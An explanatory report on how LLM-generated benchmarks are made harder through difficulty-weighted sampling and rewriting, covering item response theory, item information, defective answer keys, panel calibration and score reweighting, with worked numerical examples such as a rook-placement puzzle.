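# Difficulty-weighted sampling and harder rewrites in LLM-generated benchmarks: does added complexity make evaluations more informative?

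## How generated benchmarks are built and what makes a question informative

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. People used to write the questions, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write them too. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each question costs half a cent and takes less than half a minute to generate. However, a model's first drafts are often too easy to distinguish strong models from one another. Benchmark builders respond with difficulty-weighted sampling, which selects drafts to get a planned mix of easy and hard questions, and complexity enhancement, which rewrites easy drafts to add steps, constraints or context. Both tend to lower scores. It is much less clear that the lower scores carry more information about the ability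 the builder set out to measure, because a question can also become harder by being confusing or by having a wrong answer in the answer key.

In this report, an *item* is a question with its reference answer (the *key*) and the rule for scoring responses against that key. The *generator* is the language model that writes or rewrites items. A *panel* is a fixed set of models that the builder tests on the items to measure how hard the items are.

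### One item from draft to score

Gaokao2023en, a set of 385 mathematics questions, includes a chess puzzle that asks for the largest k such that six black rooks and k white rooks can stand on an 8 × 8 board with every rook attacking only rooks of the opposite colour. The listed answer is 14. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a procedure they named BenchFill to turn this puzzle into a slightly harder one. The example illustrates most of what happens to a generated item.

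The draft already existed in this case, but builders who start without one have the generator write it. Schmidt (2026) describes such a pipeline for actuarial exam questions in *ActuBench*. One model writes a question, a single correct answer and a rationale, using a learning objective from the international actuaries' syllabus and notes condensed from Wikipedia articles. Another model adds three wrong options, each meant to catch a particular misconception.

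The next step is to estimate difficulty. Sun and colleagues had 12 models attempt every item in Gaokao2023en eight times each, then used the successes and failures to estimate how much ability each item requires. On a scale from 0 (the easiest item in the benchmark) to 1 (the hardest), the rook puzzle has an estimated difficulty of 0.864.

Once each item has a difficulty, the builder can compare the items with the *target difficulty distribution*, the mix of easy and hard items that the benchmark should have. The builder draws fewer items from a level that has too many, but somebody has to write new ones for a level that has none. Sun and colleagues looked for the widest gaps on the difficulty scale. One was centered at 0.885, just above the rook puzzle.

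A generator rewrote existing items over several rounds, using the target difficulty and some neighbouring items as a guide. The variant that was kept has a 9 × 9 board and seven black rooks.

The new board needs a new answer key. In any row, a black rook must stand between each pair of neighbouring white rooks, so a row holds at most one more white rook than black. Nine rows and seven black rooks therefore allow at most 7 + 9 = 16 white rooks. This maximum is reached with the black rooks on the seven inner squares of a long diagonal and the white rooks on the sixteen squares that border it. The same argument gives 6 + 8 = 14 for the original puzzle. A second language model checked the answer key of each variant, the panel answered the variants that passed, and at least three human experts reviewed the final choice. The panel's answers gave the new puzzle a rating of 0.886, almost exactly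 on target, although solving it requires no idea that the original didn't.

The last step is scoring. The model under test answers each item, a scoring rule compares its answer with the key, and the benchmark score is usually the share of items it gets right. The comparison is trivial when the answer is a number such as 16 but harder when it is free text, for which Schmidt uses another language model as judge.

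### Why builders want harder items

A benchmark is *saturated* when most models get nearly everything right. A current example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports scores between 92.6% and 96.0% for six recent models from three companies, a spread of about seven questions. On a test this size, chance alone moves a score near 95% by roughly 1.5 points in either direction, so most of the order among the six could be luck. Programming benchmarks have the same problem. *BenchEvolver* (2026) starts from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, and frontier models now pass the easy ones more than 99% of the time.

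Generated benchmarks can also run out of headroom because generators write easy items by default. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) noticed that their generator kept proposing well-known topics. They also cite an earlier benchmark, written from a model's memory alone, on which ChatGPT already scored above 97%.

Yuan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini for questions at ten difficulty levels and compared the hardest fifth with the hardest part of a human-written benchmark. The generated questions were easier in mathematics, where their panel's error rate was 63.5% against 75.2% on the human-written ones, and in general academic knowledge (58.7% against 75.1%), but harder in commonsense (62.6% against 56.9%). The true gap in mathematics is probably larger. When the researchers added steps to catch wrong answer keys, the error rate on the hardest generated questions fell from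 62.8% to 51.5%. They suspect that much of the earlier difficulty came from wrong keys marking correct answers as errors.

GPT-4o mini is now an old, small model, but Schmidt's results suggest that newer generators have the same problem. Schmidt drafted items with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its reasoning mode, tested them on models, and kept the 100 hardest multiple-choice items. An open-weight model that costs almost nothing to run still answered 97 of them correctly.

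### Difficulty, discrimination and validity

*Difficulty* means how much ability an item demands. Builders infer it from which models fail the item, which makes it relative to a panel. An item that defeats nine in ten weak models may well be easier than one that defeats half of a strong group, and a bare failure rate hides the difference. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the items together. Its simplest version has one parameter per item:

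P = σ(θ − b)

P is the probability that a given model answers a given item correctly. θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. If every panel member answers every item equally often, the formula ranks items in the same order as their failure rates do. It also puts items and models on a common scale and makes it possible to compare items that different models have answered.

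The one-parameter version assumes that all items separate strong from weak models equally sharply. The two-parameter version drops that assumption:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The new symbol a, always positive, is the item's *discrimination*, meaning how strongly success on the item is related to ability as measured by the other items. The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A model one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of success if a = 2 but only 62% if a = 0.5. When a is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, so the item provides almost no information about ability.

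Neither number establishes what the item tests. That is a question of *validity*, the degree to which a score supports the claim about ability that people make from it. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) use a narrower working definition, that a valid benchmark should predict how a model behaves outside it. They test this by measuring how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same capability. This detects many validity problems, but two benchmarks that share a flaw will also agree.

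### How much one answer can tell

IRT also gives an exact measure of how much a single item narrows the estimate of a model's ability. Let u be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. The log-likelihood of that one answer is

ℓ(θ) = u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P)

Since P is a logistic curve, its slope is dP/dθ = aP(1 − P). Differentiating ℓ and cancelling terms leaves

dℓ/dθ = a(u − P)

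Statisticians define the (Fisher) information in an observation as the variance of this derivative. The answer u has variance P(1 − P), and the constant a comes out squared, so the *item information* is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

For a = 1 the numbers are easy to work out:

| Chance of success | Ability minus difficulty | Item information | Items needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | +3.9 | 0.02 | 12.8 |
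| 90% | +2.2 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2% | −3.9 | 0.02 | 12.8 |

If a model's answers are independent of one another once its ability is fixed, the information from each item adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. With a hundred items, that error is about 0.2 units if the model has a 50% chance of success on each item, and about 0.7 units if the chance is 98%.

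The table is symmetric, so making an item harder can either increase or reduce the information it provides. If the models under test solve an item 98% of the time, raising its difficulty by 3.9 units makes it nearly thirteen times as informative, but raising it by 7.8 units lowers the success rate to 2% and returns the information to its original level. A harder item is more informative only if its difficulty has moved closer to the ability of the models taking the test. Esposito and Zhang (2026) assume the same shape in the economic model of benchmarks in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, where an item's power to discriminate peaks at the capability of the frontier models and falls on both sides. In IRT, the peak follows from the logistic curve and doesn't have to be assumed.

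An item with high discrimination still gives little information if its difficulty is far from the ability of the model being tested. At the peak, where ability matches difficulty, an item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1. Two units from the peak, it gives less (0.07 against 0.10), because a steeper curve flattens out sooner.

With multiple-choice questions, an item that is too hard is less informative than one that is equally far too easy. A model guessing at random picks the right one of four options a quarter of the time, so Sun and colleagues add a guessing parameter g: P = g + (1 − g)σ(θ − b). With g = 0.25, information where ability equals difficulty drops from 0.25 to 0.15. For an item 3.9 units too easy, it drops from 0.020 to 0.015, but for an item 3.9 units too hard, it drops from 0.020 to about 0.001. Making an item too hard therefore loses much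 more information with four options than with open answers, and four-option questions are a common format for generated items.

### Three uses of a benchmark

The formula measures how informative a question is about a model's position on the ability scale. People use benchmarks for at least three purposes, and the formula suits some of them better than others.

One purpose of a benchmark is to rank models. An item helps with this if the models being compared have different chances of solving it. Li and colleagues define a benchmark's difficulty as the error rate of the best model and its separability as the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. The six GPQA Diamond scores above give a difficulty of 4% and a separability of about one percentage point. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark at the other extreme, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 conjectures that were still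 open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero, so the difficulty is 97%, but the separability is again about one percentage point. A ranking also depends on the mix of items. Sun and colleagues point out that two models that tie on easy questions and differ on hard ones will look nearly equal on a mostly easy benchmark and far apart on a mostly hard one.

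Tracking one model's progress, for example during training, requires items with a wide range of difficulty because the model's ability changes. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and found that the most informative items shifted from very easy ones at the start to very difficult ones at the end. A set of items matched to today's frontier would be excellent for ranking today's best models but nearly useless for tracking a small model as it learns. No single benchmark stays useful over longer periods, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many of them into one scale.

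The remaining use is to claim that a capability is present or absent. For these claims, item information matters little and validity matters most. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the Erdős conjectures is two problems out of 68, which is weak evidence about how five systems compare. But it is strong evidence that an AI system can settle an open conjecture without human help, because a solution counts only if Lean, a computer proof checker, accepts it. A claim of absence rests on failures, and a failure is evidence only if the item was sound, the model had a fair chance to show what it could do, and the item tested the capability in question.

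### Defective items and irrelevant difficulty

Suppose the generator had enlarged the rook puzzle to a 9 × 9 board but left the key at 14. A model that correctly reasons to 16 would get no credit. This is a *defective item*, one with a wrong key, an ambiguous or unsolvable question, or a faulty scorer. Now suppose the key is right, but the solver has to multiply k by 48,731 and then by 90,217 before answering. The item is sound, but some failures will now be multiplication errors. If the benchmark is supposed to measure combinatorial reasoning, the multiplication adds *irrelevant difficulty*, which is difficulty in a sound item that comes from something other than the ability under test. The same multiplication would be relevant in a benchmark of arithmetic, where the irrelevant difficulty would come from the rook puzzle.

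Yuan and colleagues separate the two problems by scoring generated items for "faithfulness" (the question is well defined and the key is correct) and for "alignment" (the item tests the ability the builder asked for). *BenchEvolver* groups ambiguous wording, underspecified constraints and unnatural edge cases as false difficulty. Keeping the two problems separate seems worthwhile, since correcting the key fixes the first rook puzzle but not the second.

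When a panel of models fails a question, a builder can't tell from the failures alone whether the question is defective, hard for an irrelevant reason, or hard in the intended way. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark of image and text questions, the builders tested 2,200 generated candidates on four models. All four missed 147 of the questions that went on to manual review, and the builders treated such unanimous failure as a sign that a question might be hard, ambiguous or invalid. Discrimination (*a*) helps somewhat in finding defects. If the answer key is wrong, strong models lose credit at least as often as weak ones, so *a* is low. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the low-discrimination questions in their data had wrong labels. Irrelevant difficulty is harder to detect this way because models that reason better usually multiply better too. The rook puzzle with the long multiplication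 could therefore have respectable difficulty and high discrimination while partly measuring multiplication.

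## Estimating how hard a generated question is

A benchmark with a planned mix of easy and hard items needs a difficulty label for each item. The most direct way to get a label is to run a panel of models on the item, but this takes a lot of compute when there are many drafts. BenchFill, the procedure Sun and colleagues used on the rook puzzle, can try up to 128 rewrites to fill one gap in a benchmark. If 12 models each make eight attempts at every rewrite, a single new item could require about 12,000 answers.

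A builder can label difficulty with less effort by requesting a level in the prompt, having a model rate the finished item, counting the steps in its solution, or having one model attempt it several times. Most of these labels poorly predict which items a panel will fail.

### Asking a model for a level or a rating

Yuan and colleagues tested several difficulty labels on questions that GPT-4o mini wrote for the academic subjects in MMLU-Pro, a human-written multiple-choice benchmark. They treated the average error rate of 21 models on each question as its true difficulty, then computed the Spearman rank correlation between each label and these error rates. The correlation is 1 if the label puts the questions in the same order as the error rates, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

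The difficulty level requested in the prompt had a correlation of 0.037 with how often models failed the question, so asking GPT-4o mini for a very hard question instead of an easy one made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini's ratings of finished questions had a correlation of only 0.089. The 2025 preprint by Yuan and colleagues, which used a smaller panel of 12 models, gives 0.021 for the requested level and the same 0.089 for ratings, so the rating figure probably comes from that smaller panel. Human labels were not much better. The five human-assigned difficulty levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, had a correlation of 0.178 with the panel's error rates.

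Newer models are not always better at judging difficulty. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked several generations of GPT models to label questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard, and compared the answers with the test's own labels. GPT-5.4 labelled only 3 of the 65 hard questions as hard and 37 as easy, while the older GPT-4.1 labelled 28 as hard. GPT-5's agreement with the test's labels fell from 0.41 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.22 at its highest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues suspect a "curse of knowledge", meaning that a model that solves everything easily can't tell where a student would struggle.

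At the highest setting, GPT-5's labels still had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the test's labels, so it was not simply guessing. It preserved a fair amount of the difficulty order but placed nearly every item at the easy end of the scale. Its labels may be good enough for picking the harder half of a set of drafts, but not for finding an item at a particular difficulty.

These results concern what students find hard, but a benchmark builder usually wants to know what models find hard. Ratings are weak predictors of that too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models rate the difficulty of exam questions and also answer them. On average, models rated a question they got wrong as harder than one they got right 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 did best, at 67%.

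Comparing the difficulty of two items may be easier than rating one. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) sets up such comparisons for medical exams and presents each pair in both orders, in case a model's choice depends on which item comes first. An older result suggests that success depends on the subject. Ding, Deng and colleagues built *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a collection of questions with difficulty labels, and compared GPT-4 Turbo's pairwise judgments with labels from an IRT fit to the answers of thousands of models. The two agreed on 84% of pairs of school mathematics problems, but on only 62% of science pairs and 60% of commonsense pairs.

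### Counting steps and words

A builder can also estimate difficulty without relying on judgment, by counting something such as the number of reasoning steps in the solution. This requires no panel, and the count doesn't change when new models appear. But it treats all steps as equal, so a routine multiplication counts as much as the one idea that makes a problem solvable.

There is little direct evidence on how well step counts predict difficulty. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yi and colleagues, who used eight features to sort 263 mathematics questions from a college entrance exam into three difficulty levels with 81% accuracy. Reasoning steps were one of the features, but others included the complexity of the calculations and the knowledge required, so the result doesn't show how much the step count contributed.

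Counts of this kind can also end up measuring length. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) scored 4,238 generated business scenarios in three tiers (simple, moderate and complex), using a fixed formula that adds points for features such as separate actions, alternative paths and conflicting information. The scores correlated with word count at 0.91. Complex scenarios are longer by design, but controlling for tier only lowered the correlation to 0.86. The paper's own criterion for a score distinct from length was a correlation below 0.30.

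Doleh and colleagues call the correlation between their complexity score and text length "expected and defensible". The theories behind their formula define complexity through actions, paths and demands on the solver, and a scenario with more of these takes more words to describe. This is a fair explanation of why some correlation exists, but it doesn't show that the score measures anything beyond length. They concede that the score "does not cleanly separate structural complexity from text length".

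The bigger problem is that they did not compare the scores with human ratings or anyone's error rates, so it is unclear whether high-scoring scenarios are harder to get right. The scores separate the three tiers well, but partly because the prompt told the generator how many analytical steps and data elements each tier needed, and the pipeline rejected scenarios that scored two tiers away from the target. Five language models agreed almost perfectly when they scored 44 of the scenarios, but they could have been responding to length. Rewriting items to raise such a score may mostly make them longer.

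### Letting one model take the test

Yuan and colleagues got a much better label when they had GPT-4o mini answer its own questions instead of rating them. Their label is the share of its answers that disagree with the key:

γ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[ŷⱼ ≠ y]

Here y is the key, ŷⱼ is the model's answer on attempt j, and T is the number of attempts. The term 1[ŷⱼ ≠ y] equals 1 if the answer differs from the key and 0 otherwise. On the MMLU-Pro subjects, γ correlated with the panel's error rate at 0.415.

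γ cannot distinguish a hard item from one with a wrong key, because both produce disagreement. Suppose the model solves the 9 × 9 rook puzzle in nine attempts out of ten. If the key is 16, then γ = 0.1 and the item counts as easy. If the key is still 14 from the old board, γ is at least 0.9 and the same item counts as one of the hardest.

The correlation of 0.415 may overstate how well γ predicts difficulty, because a wrong answer key raises both γ and the panel's error rate. Wrong keys probably don't explain the whole correlation, since Yuan and colleagues found a similar one (0.424) on mathematics items after two steps that correct keys. However, their pipeline computes γ before the second step, so an item whose key is corrected in that step can keep its high difficulty label unless the builder recomputes γ.

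A few defective items could matter a lot at the hard end. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 finished items by hand and found three wrong keys and three confusing questions, a defect rate of 7.5%. At that rate, a benchmark of 500 items would have about 38 defective ones. If γ placed all of them in the hardest fifth, they would make up more than a third of it. This is a worst case, but a label based on disagreement makes defective items more likely to be rated as hard.

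γ doesn't measure whether the wrong answers agree with each other. If nine attempts all give 16 and the key is 14, the key is probably wrong. If they give nine different answers, the question is more likely to be hard or confusing.

Another limitation is that γ reflects only one model. If a strong model answers every draft correctly, every draft gets a γ of zero, even if weaker models would fail some of them much more often than others.

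### Calibrating a new item against a panel

A panel replaces the single test-taker with several of different ability. The simplest panel label is the failure rate. An IRT fit uses the same answers, but refitting the whole model for each new item would be slow. Sun and colleagues avoid this with *online calibration*, which estimates only the new item's difficulty:

1. Fit the IRT model once to the panel's answers on the original benchmark. This gives each panel member j an ability θⱼ.
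2. Hold these abilities fixed.
3. Run each panel member on the new item Kⱼ times and count its correct answers, cⱼ.
4. Find the difficulty b that makes those counts most likely.

In symbols, the last step maximises

Σⱼ [cⱼ ln σ(θⱼ − b) + (Kⱼ − cⱼ) ln(1 − σ(θⱼ − b))]

over b. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simpler condition:

Σⱼ Kⱼ σ(θⱼ − b) = Σⱼ cⱼ

The left side is the expected number of correct answers under the IRT model at difficulty b, and the right side is the number the panel gave. Calibration finds the value of b that makes the two equal.

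For example, a panel has three models with abilities −1, 0 and 2. Each model attempts a new item eight times. They answer correctly 0, 2 and 7 times, or 9 times in total. The table shows the expected number of correct answers at three possible difficulties.

| Difficulty b | Model with θ = −1 | Model with θ = 0 | Model with θ = 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.15 | 4.00 | 7.05 | 13.20 |
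| 1 | 0.95 | 2.15 | 5.85 | 8.95 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 4.00 | 5.33 |

The observed total of 9 is slightly above 8.95, so the estimate is just below 1, at about 0.99. Adding up the information from the 24 attempts gives a standard error of about 0.5. A panel of 12 models with the same spread of abilities would halve it. Both standard errors are somewhat too low because the calculation assumes that repeated attempts are independent, while a model that misreads a question once is likely to misread it again.

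Now suppose the counts had been 7, 2 and 0, with the weakest model doing best and the strongest failing every time, as could happen if the answer key were wrong. The total is still 9, so the estimated difficulty is still 0.99, and a builder who looks only at that estimate will miss the problem. A builder who also checks how well the counts fit the IRT model will notice it, because the reversed pattern is about a billion times less likely under that model than the original one.

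This weakens one of the arguments for IRT. Sun and colleagues prefer it to failure rates because it should matter which models fail an item, but the one-parameter version ignores this when all models make the same number of attempts. The two-parameter version would give the reversed pattern a low discrimination, but Sun and colleagues could not fit that version reliably. On 21 of their 25 benchmarks, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured the simpler model. On the other four, problems with the two-parameter fits made their estimates untrustworthy.

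Online calibration also fails for the hardest items. If no panel member solves an item, the likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty b increases, so the formula gives no finite estimate. The builder then needs a stronger panel or an extra assumption about how hard items can be, and still has to find out whether the item is solvable.

Noise in difficulty estimates also matters when builders use them to select items. The estimated difficulties of the items BenchFill selected were on average only 0.005 from their targets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The true difficulties are probably further away, because BenchFill keeps the candidate whose estimate is closest to the target.

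Like IRT, EIP estimates question difficulty and model ability together. Sun and colleagues mention this method, which the 2026 paper *RankLLM* introduced. It represents models and questions as two sets of points in a graph and infers difficulty and ability from which questions each model gets right or wrong. It therefore still requires running a panel of models on the questions, as IRT does.

### Hard for people and hard for models

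Panel labels measure how difficult items are for models. To claim, for example, that a model can solve problems that most students can't, a builder also needs to know whether the same items are difficult for people.

Early evidence for IRT difficulty labels was encouraging. Ding and colleagues checked theirs by showing pairs of questions to 50 participants, asking which was harder, and taking the majority of five votes on each pair. The labels matched the human choice on 94% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but on 74% of pairs of science questions and 73% of pairs of commonsense questions, which many participants said were hard to rank. However, people's judgments of difficulty may differ from their actual error rates.

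Li, Chen and colleagues used exams with difficulty data from real students. They fitted a one-parameter IRT model to the answers of 21 language models, then compared the student data with both the IRT difficulty estimates and the language models' own difficulty ratings.

| Exam | Student difficulty vs. IRT difficulty | Student difficulty vs. model ratings (average) | Items that 90% of models solve |
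|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | 0.13 | 75.6% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 0.30 | 35.6% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 0.29 | 45.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 0.41 | 54.6% |

The first two number columns are rank correlations. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that how hard a question is for models matches its difficulty for students even less well than the models' ratings do. The averages in the two columns are almost the same, so they don't support this. The conclusion holds only in comparison with the better raters, such as GPT-4.1, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.44.

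Much of the mismatch in the table looks like a ceiling effect. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were solved by more than 90% of the models. Questions that were easy for students but that most models failed made up at most 1.3% of any exam. When nearly every model solves a question, the results can't show whether it is slightly or far too easy for them. The low correlations therefore don't show that difficulty for models and students would diverge on questions that challenge both. A ceiling effect could also help explain the better agreement in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, whose labels came from thousands of models, including many weak ones.

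Models can also rank items by difficulty fairly well but misjudge their absolute difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) notes that models can preserve much of the order found with human examinees, although how much varies widely between subjects and tests. Their answers still make the items look too easy. For instance, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-item national exam in Brazil.

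Telling strong models to answer like weak students does little to correct for this, so a panel that needs weak members has to include models that really are weak. When Li, Chen and colleagues gave models this instruction, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 answered 94.6% of the medical questions correctly under normal instructions and 93.9% when playing a weak student.

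### When the panel changes

Sun and colleagues tested how much their labels depend on any one model. They removed each of their 12 models in turn, refitted the difficulties, and compared the new ranking of the items with the original. The average rank correlation was at least 0.97 on every benchmark tested, and the lowest individual value was 0.91, so no single model determines the labels. But removing one of 12 models is a much smaller change than replacing the panel with a new generation of models.

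An item's failure rate falls when the panel gets stronger. An item with b = 1 has an expected failure rate of 63% on the three-model panel above. Replacing each model with one whose ability is two units higher lowers the expected rate to 27%, even though the item is the same.

IRT can correct for this if the builder runs the new models on some of the old items, which places their abilities on the old scale. The item's difficulty then stays at 1. If the builder fits the new panel from scratch, the zero point of the scale can move, and then the new difficulties are not comparable with the old ones.

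Rescaling creates a similar problem. The rook puzzle's score of 0.864 only shows its position between the easiest and hardest items in Gaokao2023en, so an item with the same score in another benchmark may be much easier or harder. Adding an item harder than any now in the set and rescaling would also lower the rook puzzle's score.

Adjusting the scale doesn't help if models improve unevenly. If a new generation becomes much better at algebra but not at geometry, algebra items that used to be harder than certain geometry items may now be easier, which changes the order of difficulty. Sun and colleagues drew their panel for non-agentic benchmarks from open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Their labels describe what is hard for that panel, so a builder comparing today's strongest models would need to check that the order still holds for those models.

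## Sampling questions to a target difficulty

After labeling items by difficulty, a benchmark's builder must choose how many easy and hard ones to include, and this choice can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A solves 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, while model B solves 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones. A ranks first only if more than two-thirds of the items are easy.

| Share of easy items | Score of model A | Score of model B |
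|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82 | 80 |
| 67% | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 65 |

A leads whenever more than two thirds of the items are easy. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of problems. *RankLLM* (2026) makes the same point about popular benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and MATH, whose accuracy scores count every item equally. Every benchmark has some mix of difficulties, whether or not its builder chose it.

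### Getting the chosen mix

The simplest method is to set a quota for each difficulty level and keep generating items until every quota is full. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had several language models write items in batches, with quotas for five difficulty levels as well as for topics and question formats. After each batch, a program requested a "top-up" batch of items for the quotas that were still short. The models wrote 16,669 items, of which 14,893 passed the quality checks.

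However, the difficulty levels in these quotas are the generators' own labels. The levels requested from GPT-4o mini had almost no relation to how often models failed its questions, so a full quota of level-five items may contain few hard ones. A builder can avoid this by running each batch on a panel before counting it towards the quota, but that requires many drafts when hard items are rare. If one draft in twenty is hard, 100 hard items take about 2,000 drafts.

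With a large pool of labelled items, the builder can instead draw items at random, giving the scarce levels a higher chance of selection. The scarcest level then limits the benchmark's size. If 50 of 1,000 items are hard and the target is 60% hard items, the benchmark can have at most 83 items.

In *Better Datasets Start from RefineLab*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine removal with generation to avoid shrinking the benchmark. Their default target is no easy items, 40% medium and 60% hard. Their program, RefineLab, can delete an item, generate a new one, or rewrite the wrong options of a multiple-choice item. It estimates how much each operation would improve the dataset and how many tokens (the units of text that models process) it would use, then chooses the combination with the largest total gain within a token limit. To label a new item, a language model compares it with reference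 items, and the results give the item an Elo rating, as in chess.

After RefineLab's changes to GSM8K, the gap between the first and fifth of seven models grew from 2.2 to 11.8 points, while the best score fell from 97% to 80%. It is unclear how much of this comes from the new difficulty mix, because RefineLab also changed the mix of topics. For example, it added geometry problems, and one model's accuracy on geometry fell by more than 60 points. RefineLab also based its difficulty levels on a language model's comparisons rather than on which questions a panel got wrong.

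Some benchmark builders favour hard questions without setting a target mix. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly show their generator the hardest drafts so far and ask for a harder one. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of safety, security and privacy, scores every candidate question and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring one that isn't too similar to those already chosen. The largest part of the score measures how well a question separates models, rather than how hard it is.

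### Dropping items that most models solve

Another common shortcut is to drop the items that nearly all models get right. Benchmarks can contain many such items. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, ran 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 image-understanding benchmarks, and average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the questions. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from five text benchmarks and found that 27.1% of the questions did not distinguish between models, because either all models succeeded (17.3%) or all failed (9.8%).

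Dropping items that all the models solve makes the differences between their scores larger but no more certain. Suppose two models solve 90 and 85 of 100 items, and both solve the same 50 easy ones. Without those 50, their scores are 80% and 70%. The gap has doubled from 5 to 10 points, but it is still a difference of five items.

Something similar happened with MMGist. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues removed defective questions, saturated questions, and questions that models could answer without seeing the image, which left 7,262. They report that discrimination among 27 models, measured as the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by the mean score, rose by 78%. The mean fell from 62 to 42, which by itself raises this ratio by about half, while the standard deviation rose by only about 20%. The order of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98), so the main benefit is having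 69% fewer questions to run.

Choosing questions because models failed them also exaggerates their difficulty. *ARCH-B* kept 1,013 of its 2,200 generated questions for manual review because at most two of four models answered them correctly. A question that each model independently has a 75% chance of solving still has a 26% chance of passing this filter. New models will then answer it correctly more often than the filter results suggested. Such a filter also favours questions with wrong answer keys.

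### Reweighting instead of resampling

A builder who can't change the items can still change how much each one counts. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make benchmarks smaller, mentions group weights as a correction for uneven selection. Each item's weight is

w = (target share of its difficulty level) / (sampled share of that level)

For example, a benchmark might have 80 easy and 20 hard items when the target is an even split. Each easy item then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hard item a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If Model A solves 76 easy items and 6 hard ones, its weighted score is (76 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5)/100 = 62.5%. This is the score it would get on an evenly split benchmark.

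The weighted score is noisier, because 20 hard items now determine half of it. Let t be a level's target share, p the model's chance of success at that level, and n the number of items sampled from it. Adding up over the levels, the variance of the weighted score is

Σ t²p(1 − p)/n

For model A, this gives a standard error of 5.3 points, compared with 3.6 points for 50 easy and 50 hard items. The builder would need about 215 items in the 80-to-20 split to match the precision of 100 evenly split ones. With either split, 100 items are far too few to confirm that B is 2.5 points better than A.

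The problem gets worse when the scarce level has fewer items. If only two of the 100 items were hard, each would have a weight of 25, and a single answer would move the score by 25 points. With no hard items, reweighting would be impossible.

Weights can also make a score slightly more stable. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests how often models make up facts, weights questions by their estimated difficulty. This lowered the average standard deviation of the models' scores from 2.57 to 2.45 percentage points and changed the mean accuracy by 0.05, probably because some test runs happen to draw harder questions than others and the weights offset part of the difference.

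### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Sun and colleagues derive general results about how the mix of difficulties affects scores. They write s(z) for a model's expected success rate on items of difficulty z, where z ranges from 0 to 1. The benchmark score is the average of s(z) over all items, so the benchmark acts as a probability distribution over difficulty. The target mix is another distribution over the same scale.

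To measure the mismatch between the two, they use the Wasserstein distance W, which is the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to produce the target mix. If the target is uniform, meaning that items are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the calculation is simple. Sort the n items by difficulty and compare each with its evenly spaced position:

W = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ − (i − ½)/n|

Their first theorem limits how much a mismatch can distort a comparison. Let L be the most that one model's lead over another can change per unit of difficulty. Then

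|lead on the benchmark − lead under the target mix| ≤ L × W

For example, if the easy items are at z = 0.25 and the hard ones at z = 0.75, model B's lead over model A rises from −5 points to +10 over a distance of 0.5, so L is 30 points per unit. Going from 80% easy items to 50% moves 30% of the items by 0.5, so W = 0.15. The theorem allows a distortion of up to 30 × 0.15 = 4.5 points, which is exactly how much B's lead changes, from −2 to +2.5. If B's lead under the target mix had been larger than 4.5 points, the ranking could not have flipped.

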